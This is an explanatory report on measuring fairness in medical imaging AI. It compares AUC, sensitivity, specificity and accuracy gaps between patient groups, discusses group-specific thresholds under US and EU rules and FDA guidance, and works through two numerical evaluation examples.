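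The pattern looks like a shift in scores, as in the earlier example of a scanner that raises everyone's score. In Boston, the racial group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, compared with 29 expected if the two were unrelated. Among Boston patients under 40, Hispanic patients had a median false positive rate of 13% and a median sensitivity of 50%, compared with 28% and 70% for white patients. The evidence is weaker at Stanford, where the same group was lowest on both measures in 48 models, compared with 39 expected. No racial gap in sensitivity was statistically significant at either hospital, probably because each finding appears in few images.

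Pooling the hospitals' data gave a misleading answer. The racial gap in AUC was significant in 40 of the 117 models, but all the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones from Stanford, so differences between hospitals were mixed into the comparison between races.

Lotfinia and colleagues also trained 22 more encoders, some of them on equal numbers of images from each racial category, and added an untrained one with random weights. Within each hospital, none of the 299 resulting models had a significant racial gap in AUC. The median gap in false positive rate was 0.096 with racially balanced images and 0.093 with the random encoder, against 0.092 for the public encoders. Balancing the encoder's training images evidently didn't reduce this gap. But the team fitted the final classifier on the ordinary data each time, so this doesn't show what balancing the data for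 the whole model would do.

They then applied a simplified test to figures from nine published studies. In these, 36 of the 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate were significant, compared with at most one of the 34 gaps in AUC. In one of the nine, the original underdiagnosis study, miss rates in Boston differed by 12.2 points between groups defined by race and sex, and chance would explain only about 1.7 points of that. Dermatologists in one study also had error rates that differed significantly between patient groups and AUCs that did not, so a person's threshold can vary between groups too.

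### What the AUC tests could have missed

Two groups can have different AUCs even when a test finds no significant gap. In the median Boston model, the gap had to exceed about 0.082 to count as significant, even before correction for the number of models, and at Stanford it had to exceed 0.065. In the table at the start of this section, the weaker-ranking group's AUC is 0.065 lower than the other group's, which lowers its accuracy by about 7 points. A gap that large could be missed by the Boston test.

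Lotfinia and colleagues measured how often their test detects an AUC gap by adding random noise to the scores of the smallest racial group. The test detected the gap 64% of the time when the median gap was 0.078, and 25% of the time when it was 0.042. These trials used patients from both hospitals, so a test within one hospital would probably detect gaps less often.

The Stanford result is still fairly reassuring, because the typical AUC gap there was almost exactly what chance would produce. In Boston the gap was somewhat larger than chance would produce, so there may be a modest real difference. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that future studies choose a margin in advance and test whether the groups' AUCs differ by less than that margin.

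Their models were also simpler than many in use, since they didn't retrain the encoders for the task. Both hospitals that recorded race are in the United States. Skin and eye images showed no significant AUC gaps by skin type, race, ethnicity or sex, but for skin type, race or ethnicity the typical gap would have had to exceed 0.074 to 0.097 to be significant.

Sutariya and Petersen found the same contrast in a single network in 2025. They used the Boston X-rays and the label "no finding", as the underdiagnosis study had, but kept only one image per patient. Specificity differed significantly between racial groups, while AUC did not. The ROC curves of Black and white patients nearly coincided, but the shared threshold fell at different points on them. The test set had 1,757 images from five racial groups, with only about 35 "no finding" images in each. A group's AUC would have to differ from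 everyone else's by about 0.1 to reach significance by Hanley and McNeil's formula. The study is therefore good evidence of a real gap in specificity but weak evidence that the AUCs were equal.

### Exceptions for age and insurance

The results for age differed from those for race. Within hospitals, AUC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 chest X-ray models, and false positive rates did in 116. Many of the models therefore rank patients less well in some age groups, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

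Insurance at first looked similar, with significant AUC gaps in 59 models. But 81% of Medicare images came from patients aged 60 or over, compared with 28% of Medicaid images and 32% of private insurance images. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared insurance groups within the same age band, no AUC gap was significant, and the number of models with a significant gap in false positive rate fell from 116 to 18. Some of that drop came from the smaller groups, which raised the gap expected by chance from 0.020 to 0.054. The observed gap also shrank, from 0.089 to 0.063, so much of the apparent insurance effect was probably an age effect.

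One AUC gap between women and men recurred across models. In PadChest, a Spanish image collection, seven of nine models for detecting an enlarged heart had a higher AUC for women, by 0.023 to 0.036.

### What separate thresholds repair

Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that developers and hospitals could examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model. They didn't test any method of changing thresholds, and whether a hospital should change them is disputed.

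Giving the shifted-score group from the opening table its own threshold makes both of its error rates match the other group's. False alarms fall from 43 to 16 per 100 healthy patients, but missed cases rise from 3 to 16 per 100 sick patients. For young Hispanic patients in Boston, a lower threshold would do the opposite, finding more disease but causing more false alarms.

Much of the disagreement depends on what a score means in each group. In the shifted-score example, a score of 1.5 means a 73% chance of disease in the main group but only 34% in the shifted one. With a shared threshold of 1, patients with this score test positive in both groups, although those in the shifted group are probably healthy. Separate thresholds of 1 for the main group and 1.83 for the shifted group both correspond to a 50% risk of disease, which is hard to object to on clinical grounds.

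Separate thresholds are harder to defend for the earlier model that turns the invented test's score into an accurate probability of disease. At a shared threshold of 50%, it missed 16% of cases in the group where half the patients were sick and 38% in the group where a fifth were. To miss 16% in both groups, the hospital would have to lower the second group's threshold to 20%. Two people with the same 30% risk would then get different results because of their group.

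AUC and error rates look the same in both situations, so the results of Lotfinia and colleagues can't show which one applies to chest X-rays, but a calibration check can. If patients with the same score are equally likely to have the disease in every group, a shared threshold already treats equal risks equally. If they aren't, the scores need correcting, and separate thresholds for each group are one way to do that.

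A separate threshold based on too few patients can create a larger gap than it removes. Suppose a hospital wants 80% sensitivity in a group and sets the threshold using 50 sick patients. The true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 69% to 91%. With 1,000 sick patients, the range would be about 77.5% to 82.5%.

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) strengthens the case for allowing separate thresholds by proving that the best possible trade-offs between a decision maker's benefit and fairness between groups all come from applying group-specific thresholds to the probability of the outcome. Models trained by other methods to reach the best trade-off will therefore tend to make the same decisions, even if they never receive the patient's group. If the law forbids explicit group thresholds, a developer could get much the same result from a network whose reasoning nobody can inspect. The proof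 assumes a single fairness score and doesn't account for errors harming some individuals more than others.

A hospital can sometimes reduce a racial gap without using information about race. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in missed disease by choosing separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back. This approach is unlikely to remove every gap, because 102 of the 117 models still had significant racial gaps in false positive rate when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital and view.

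### The law and medical practice

In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024) forbids health providers that receive federal money to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the tools they use for clinical decisions. Providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that take these attributes as inputs, and to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination. A separate threshold for each race or sex uses the attribute explicitly, so a hospital would have to examine it. The ban also covers a model that reads only the image, but a provider looking for tools with these inputs is much less likely to find it.

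When the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2024) issued the rule, it cited an equation for kidney function as an example of a discriminatory threshold. The equation included an adjustment for Black patients, who therefore needed more advanced kidney failure to receive the same care. HHS also said that providers may use tools that address disparities as long as the use isn't itself prohibited discrimination. That leaves open whether a threshold that equalizes error rates would qualify.

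Since then, legal pressure has moved against using race explicitly. In July 2026 HHS ended "disparate impact" liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. A hospital no longer breaks the department's Title VI rules merely because a neutral practice has unequal effects, though HHS will still treat statistical disparities as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. A shared threshold with unequal error rates is now probably safer under Title VI than a race-specific threshold meant to correct them. The change doesn't apply to sex or age.

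The rule on decision tools is still in force. A court voided some provisions of the wider 2024 regulation in October 2025, but HHS (2026) confirmed that the others still apply. It is unclear how strictly HHS will enforce them. The American College of Radiology noted in 2025 that the department had reorganized and removed several online compliance resources, which made its intentions less clear.

Medicine has also been moving away from race-specific rules. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the US health policy organization KFF, reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have dropped them. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) discusses the example of breathing tests. For decades, doctors compared Black patients' results with lower reference values, which made the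 same measured lung function look healthier and could cost workers compensation for lung damage. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral values, and the paper cites evidence that these predict symptoms and hospital admissions better. The change will also lower some workers' payments, and the paper suggests phasing it in.

The kidney equation is the more awkward precedent for supporters of separate thresholds, because its race adjustment was meant to correct for shifted scores. Black people had, on average, higher blood levels of creatinine, the waste product that the equation uses. The adjustment delayed care, and after a race-neutral equation replaced the old one, the US transplant network ordered hospitals to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost. The American Kidney Fund's *New Study Confirms Progress Made in Transplant Equity* (2026) reports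 a median gain of 1.7 years.

Supporters can fairly reply that lowering the threshold to find more disease in an underdiagnosed group has the opposite effect. But where equalizing error rates means raising the threshold, sick people in the group would have to look sicker before anyone acted, as Black kidney patients did.

Sex and age are less contentious. Khazanchi and colleagues, who oppose race-specific lung values, also criticize current cutoffs for taking too little account of age and sex and so labeling too many women and older people as abnormal. But the federal rule covers age and sex as well as race, so clinical acceptance doesn't remove the duty to check.

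### Corrections that fail at a new hospital

Even after a hospital finds and corrects the cause of a gap, the gap may return when the model is used elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, using ordinary training and five methods meant to make models fairer or more robust. They compared how often the networks made the error that leaves sick patients untreated in each group, using one threshold for everyone.

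The corrections worked on Boston patients. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that were missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of the corrected networks closed this gap with a similar overall AUC. But for the "no finding" label, networks with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age. This would be expected if some of the corrections acted like separate thresholds on fairly accurate probabilities.

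Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from other collections. Networks with a high AUC in Boston usually had a high AUC elsewhere, but those with a small fairness gap in Boston did not always have a small one elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps at the new sites. In another three, the correlation between the two gaps was weak.

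A network trained at Stanford to recognize "no finding" missed disease equally often in men and women there. In Boston, with the same threshold, the share of sick women whom it called healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points and the share of sick men by 0.8, which left a significant gap of 3.2 points. The operating point had moved along the ROC curve, further for women than for men. Thresholds set separately for each group at Stanford could fail in the same way, so a hospital needs to check thresholds on its own patients.

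Developers usually can't test a model at every future hospital, so Yang and colleagues looked for a better way to choose one from Boston data alone. They compared each chosen model with the fairest one available at the new site, over 42 combinations of site, diagnosis and attribute. Choosing the model whose internal representation of the image carried the least information about patients' demographics worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. The training method that did best penalizes a model when a second network can work out the patient's group from that representation. These are average results, and Yang and colleagues still recommend monitoring each group's performance after a hospital starts using a model.

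*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) gives a general reason why a correction that works on one dataset may not work on another. Any training set is compatible with several conflicting explanations of how its biases arose, and a correction that suits one can be wrong under another. Relabelling, for example, helps if women appear less often among the sick because doctors miss their disease, but not if the disease is rarer in women. The data may look identical in both cases, so someone has to investigate how the hospital collected them.

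A later experiment supports targeting the cause of a gap. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) tested two remedies on networks that outline the heart in MRI scans. The generic remedy, showing the network images from the underrepresented group more often, narrowed the gap on the original data but not on external scans. The other remedy was to crop the images to the area around the heart, because earlier analysis had traced the bias to content elsewhere in the scan. Cropping improved performance for both groups on the external scans. However, outlining a heart is a different task from diagnosing disease, and causes that can be removed this easily may be rare.

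## How accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUC are reported together

A hospital that checks a model on its own patients has to decide which figures to compare between groups and how large a difference to accept. Official documents help only with the first decision. Regulators in the United States and the European Union want developers to report results for separate groups of patients, and the main reporting checklist for medical prediction models includes the same item. None of them requires equal accuracy or sets a maximum gap.

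### The FDA's advice on a single overall figure

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* in 2007. For tests that give a positive or negative result, the agency recommends presenting sensitivity and specificity together because each provides "distinct and equally important information". The FDA also recommends that companies give both as fractions and percentages, show the two-by-two table, and break the results down by hospital and by relevant demographic group.

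Researchers should report accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUC with 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges calculated so that 95% of them would contain the true value if the study were repeated many times. In an example from the FDA, a test finds 44 of the 51 sick patients in a study of 220 people. Its sensitivity is 86.3%, with an interval from 74.3% to 93.2%, which is almost 19 points wide even with 220 people in the study.

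The FDA lists sensitivity with specificity, ROC analysis and likelihood ratios as appropriate measures, but not accuracy. A positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate.

The FDA also discourages companies from relying on overall agreement alone, meaning the share of patients for whom a new test and a comparison test give the same result. The warning is about comparison tests that are sometimes wrong, but the same arithmetic applies to accuracy, which is overall agreement with a comparison test that is always right. In the FDA's illustration, two new tests each match the comparison test in 552 of 572 patients, or 96.5%. The first test is positive for only 40 of the 59 patients whom the comparison test calls positive (67.8%), and the second for 40 of 41 (97.6%). If these were one test's results in two demographic groups, checked against a perfect reference standard,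 the test would meet equal accuracy but miss 32% of the sick patients in one group and 2% in the other.

Another FDA example applies to any audit whose labels contain mistakes, as the chest X-ray labels do. In it, 220 people, 23.2% of whom are sick, take a new test with a true sensitivity of 86.3%. Judged against an imperfect comparison test, the new test seems to find 40 of 44 cases, or 90.9%. When the FDA quadruples the number of healthy people and changes nothing else, prevalence falls to 7% and the new test seems to find only 43 of 56 cases, or 76.8%.

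The new test is just as good at finding disease as before. The comparison test wrongly labels a few healthy people as sick, and with four times as many healthy people it makes four times as many such mistakes. Of the 13 cases the new test seems to miss, 12 are healthy people it correctly cleared. Measured sensitivity is therefore independent of prevalence only if the comparison test's labels are right. Two groups with these prevalences would show a 14-point gap in measured sensitivity even though the test works identically in both.

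### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA gave more specific advice in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Its examples of suitable measures are AUC, sensitivity and specificity, counts of right and wrong results, predictive values and likelihood ratios, all with confidence intervals. Accuracy is again missing, although readers can calculate it from the counts.

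Companies should also explain how the device performs in important subgroups. The FDA suggests grouping results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and type of equipment. If a device can run at several thresholds, the group results should cover each one. This is useful because most of the racial gaps in the X-ray studies were visible only at a particular threshold.

The FDA's draft comes closest to a fairness criterion where it recommends evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups "similarly", a word it does not define. The FDA warns that poor performance in one group could make a device unsafe for that group and affect which patients it is intended for. Excluding the group from the intended patients would protect it from a bad test, but could also leave its members with no test at all.

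The FDA asks for enough patients from a group to give a statistically reliable result only when a company makes a specific claim about that group. Otherwise it accepts "reasonable numbers."

The draft describes a hypothetical device that screens for a heart condition using electrocardiograms from 25,000 patients, 20% of whom have the condition. To succeed, the device must have confidence intervals with lower bounds of at least 75% for sensitivity and 50% for positive predictive value. These thresholds apply only to the whole population. Sensitivity ranges from 81.6% for American Indian and Alaska Native patients to 85.3% for White patients, and the example sets no threshold for the difference.

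The FDA left the groups' confidence intervals blank because the device is fictitious, but the intervals would be wide. American Indian and Alaska Native patients make up 1.3% of the sample, or 325 people. If a fifth of them are sick, the group's sensitivity would be estimated from 65 patients, with an interval from about 70% to 89%. Because the lower end is below 75%, the group would fail the 75% mark if it applied to each group separately.

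The example also gives each group's sensitivity and positive predictive value but not its specificity. The positive predictive value is 57.3% for White patients and 54.4% for Black patients. If 20% of each group is sick, these figures imply false positive rates of 15.9% and 17.4%. But if the prevalence among Black patients were 18.6% instead, the false positive rate would be 15.9% in both groups. Without each group's specificity or prevalence, a reader cannot tell whether the false positive rates differ.

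This guidance was still a draft in October 2026. It had been on the second-priority list in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but finalizing it had since become one of the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Even a final version would not bind companies, because FDA guidance only makes recommendations.

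According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI devices, most through a route that requires a new device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A new device can be as good as its predecessor and still have the same performance gap between groups. The report also describes the agency's recent approach as somewhat deregulatory in certain cases, so a strict limit on gaps seems unlikely soon.

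### TRIPOD+AI and the EU AI Act

*TRIPOD+AI* is a checklist for research papers on medical prediction models, published by Gary Collins and colleagues in 2024. It calls for performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic ones. It also covers known health inequalities and any steps the researchers took to make the model fair. Researchers choose which performance measures to report and explain their choice, so a paper that reports only the AUC for each group can still comply.

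The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of high-risk systems to document the overall accuracy they expect and the accuracy for each specific group of people the system is intended for. The instructions for use must also state the accuracy and how the developer measured it. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it does not define accuracy as the share of correct results or require the same level in every group. A developer could plausibly meet the documentation requirement by reporting the AUC or sensitivity for each group.

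These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The later date probably covers most diagnostic AI. The delay leaves the main duties in place, and Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real.

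### Where tolerance limits come from

Since no regulator sets a limit, researchers either report the gaps without one or choose their own. A 2026 benchmark of retinal models lists the gaps in accuracy, sensitivity, false positive rate and AUC. A 2026 study of a model for predicting hospital readmission set limits of 0.05 for the AUC gap and 0.10 for the gap in missed cases. A study of cancer mortality used a ratio, accepting a result if one group's figure was between 0.80 and 1.25 times the other's.

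The 1.25 ratio rule probably comes from American employment law. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a hiring rate below four fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of discrimination, and 1.25 is one divided by four fifths. The four-fifths threshold was a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate and was not based on the harm of a missed diagnosis.

The ratio rule can also pass or fail the same results, depending on whether it is applied to detected or missed cases. Suppose a test's sensitivity is 95% in one group and 85% in another. The ratio of the two is 0.89, which passes. But the test misses 5% of cases in the first group and 15% in the second, a ratio of 3, which fails badly. Someone who wants a pass can therefore compare detection rates instead of miss rates.

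A fixed limit on the difference between groups avoids that problem but has others. A 10-point gap in sensitivity means one extra missed case per 1,000 patients if 1% of them are sick, and 30 if 30% are. There is no obvious reason to apply the same limit in both settings, or to both a slow-growing cancer and a fatal infection.

The two readmission limits also differ in strictness. If sick patients' scores on the invented test centre on 1.6 in one group and 2 in the other, the test's AUC is 0.871 in the first group, 0.05 lower than in the second. At a threshold of 1, its sensitivity is 72.6% in the first group and 84.1% in the second, a gap of more than 11 points, which fails the 0.10 limit.

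Chance can also make a test pass or fail these limits wrongly. With 50 sick patients in each group, a test that is 84.1% sensitive in both will show a gap above a 10-point limit about one time in eight, and a test with a real gap of 15 points will pass that limit about one time in three. The AUC limit can be just as unreliable. In the Boston X-rays that Lotfinia and colleagues studied, chance alone would typically produce an AUC gap of 0.046 between the best and worst racial groups, so a model that performs equally well in every group would often fail a limit of 0.05.

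A better rule is to choose the limit in advance, based on the harm that a gap of that size would do, and require the whole confidence interval of the gap to fall within it. Drug regulators already do this when they decide whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream like the original, requiring the whole confidence interval of the ratio to fall between the same figures of 0.80 and 1.25. For overall pass marks, the FDA's AI draft similarly treats inference from estimates without their uncertainty as generally unacceptable in the main analysis. The rule makes small studies fail, which is right if the purpose is to show that groups get similar results. A failure then means only that the study has not shown this, and doesn't establish that the test is unfair.

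### A worked evaluation of two groups

Suppose a hospital uses the invented test, with a threshold of 1, on two groups of patients. In group B, every score is 0.5 too low, but the evaluator doesn't know this.

The evaluator starts by counting patients, including those for whom the software gave no result. The FDA warns that discarding unclear results will probably bias the estimates, and adds in its AI draft that software may reject the images hardest to read. Suppose the software rejected 2% of images in one group and 10% in another, and found 84% of the cases among the remaining images in each group. If rejected sick patients counted as missed, sensitivity would be 82.3% in the first group and 75.6% in the second. In this hospital the software rejected no images. Group A has 2,000 patients, of whom 400 are sick, and group B has 1,000, of whom 380 are sick.

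Next comes the AUC, which is 0.921 in both groups. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives its standard error (SE), using only the AUC and the numbers of sick and healthy patients:

SE² = [AUC × (1 − AUC) + (sick − 1) × (Q₁ − AUC²) + (healthy − 1) × (Q₂ − AUC²)] ÷ (sick × healthy)

where Q₁ = AUC ÷ (2 − AUC) and Q₂ = 2 × AUC² ÷ (1 + AUC)

The standard error of the AUC is 0.0095 in group A and 0.0100 in group B, and each 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the AUC. The 95% interval for the difference in AUC between the groups runs from −0.027 to +0.027. The test therefore ranks patients about equally well in both groups, and a difference of 0.05 is very unlikely.

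The evaluator then calculates sensitivity, specificity and accuracy at the threshold the hospital actually uses:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Prevalence | 20% | 38% |
| AUC | 0.921 (0.902 to 0.940) | 0.921 (0.901 to 0.941) |
| Sensitivity | 336/400 = 84.0% (80.1 to 87.3) | 263/380 = 69.2% (64.4 to 73.6) |
| Specificity | 1,346/1,600 = 84.1% (82.3 to 85.8) | 578/620 = 93.2% (91.0 to 94.9) |
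| Accuracy | 1,682/2,000 = 84.1% (82.4 to 85.6) | 841/1,000 = 84.1% (81.7 to 86.2) |

The test has exactly the same accuracy in both groups, but it misses 31% of the sick patients in group B and 16% in group A. The 14.8-point gap in sensitivity has a confidence interval from 8.9 to 20.7 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The accuracy gap is zero because its three parts cancel out. With group B as the first group in the formula, lower sensitivity lowers group B's accuracy by 5.6 points, higher specificity raises it by 5.6, and prevalence contributes nothing. With the groups swapped, the parts are −3.0 for sensitivity, +7.3 for specificity and −4.3 for prevalence. Sensitivity and specificity have opposite effects in either order, but the size of each effect depends on the order.

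Group B's lower sensitivity and higher specificity, despite equal AUCs, suggest that the shared threshold is the problem. The evaluator can check this by looking at patients who score close to the threshold of 1. About 20% of them are sick in group A, compared with about 62% in group B. So the hospital follows up some patients in group A with a 20% risk of disease and sends home some in group B with about three times that risk.

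Lowering group B's threshold to 0.5 would reduce missed cases from 117 to about 60 and increase false alarms from 42 to about 98. Accuracy would stay at 84.1%, so someone who tracked only accuracy would miss both the problem and the improvement. The new threshold would still correspond to a 38% risk, so the hospital would have reason to consider lowering it further. If the shift comes from a particular scanner, correcting that scanner's scores would fix the problem without using patients' demographic groups.

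The limits described above give different results for this hospital. The accuracy gap is zero, the AUC gap is well within 0.05, and the ratio of the two sensitivities is 0.82, which passes the 0.80 to 1.25 rule. Only the 0.10 limit on missed cases detects the problem.

### When accuracy differs but the error rates do not

At another hospital, the scores have no shift, and the threshold is 0.5 for everyone. The evaluation covers 2,000 patients from each of two groups:

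| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 30% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 560/600 = 93.3% | 93/100 = 93.0% |
| Specificity | 968/1,400 = 69.1% | 1,314/1,900 = 69.2% |
| Accuracy | 1,528/2,000 = 76.4% | 1,407/2,000 = 70.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 560/992 = 56.5% | 93/679 = 13.7% |

Accuracy is 6 points lower in group B (confidence interval 3.3 to 8.8 points), but both error rates are almost identical across the groups, and the difference in prevalence accounts for the whole gap. The gap is therefore no evidence of a fault in the model, although a report that gave only accuracy would show a statistically significant disparity. Retraining the model to equalize accuracy would probably make it miss more cases in group B.

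The evaluator should be less confident about sensitivity, because group B has only 100 sick patients. The interval for the sensitivity gap runs from about 5 points in favour of group B to 6 points in favour of group A, which rules out a gap of 10 points but not one of 5.

The positive predictive values still differ widely, so doctors need that figure for each group too.
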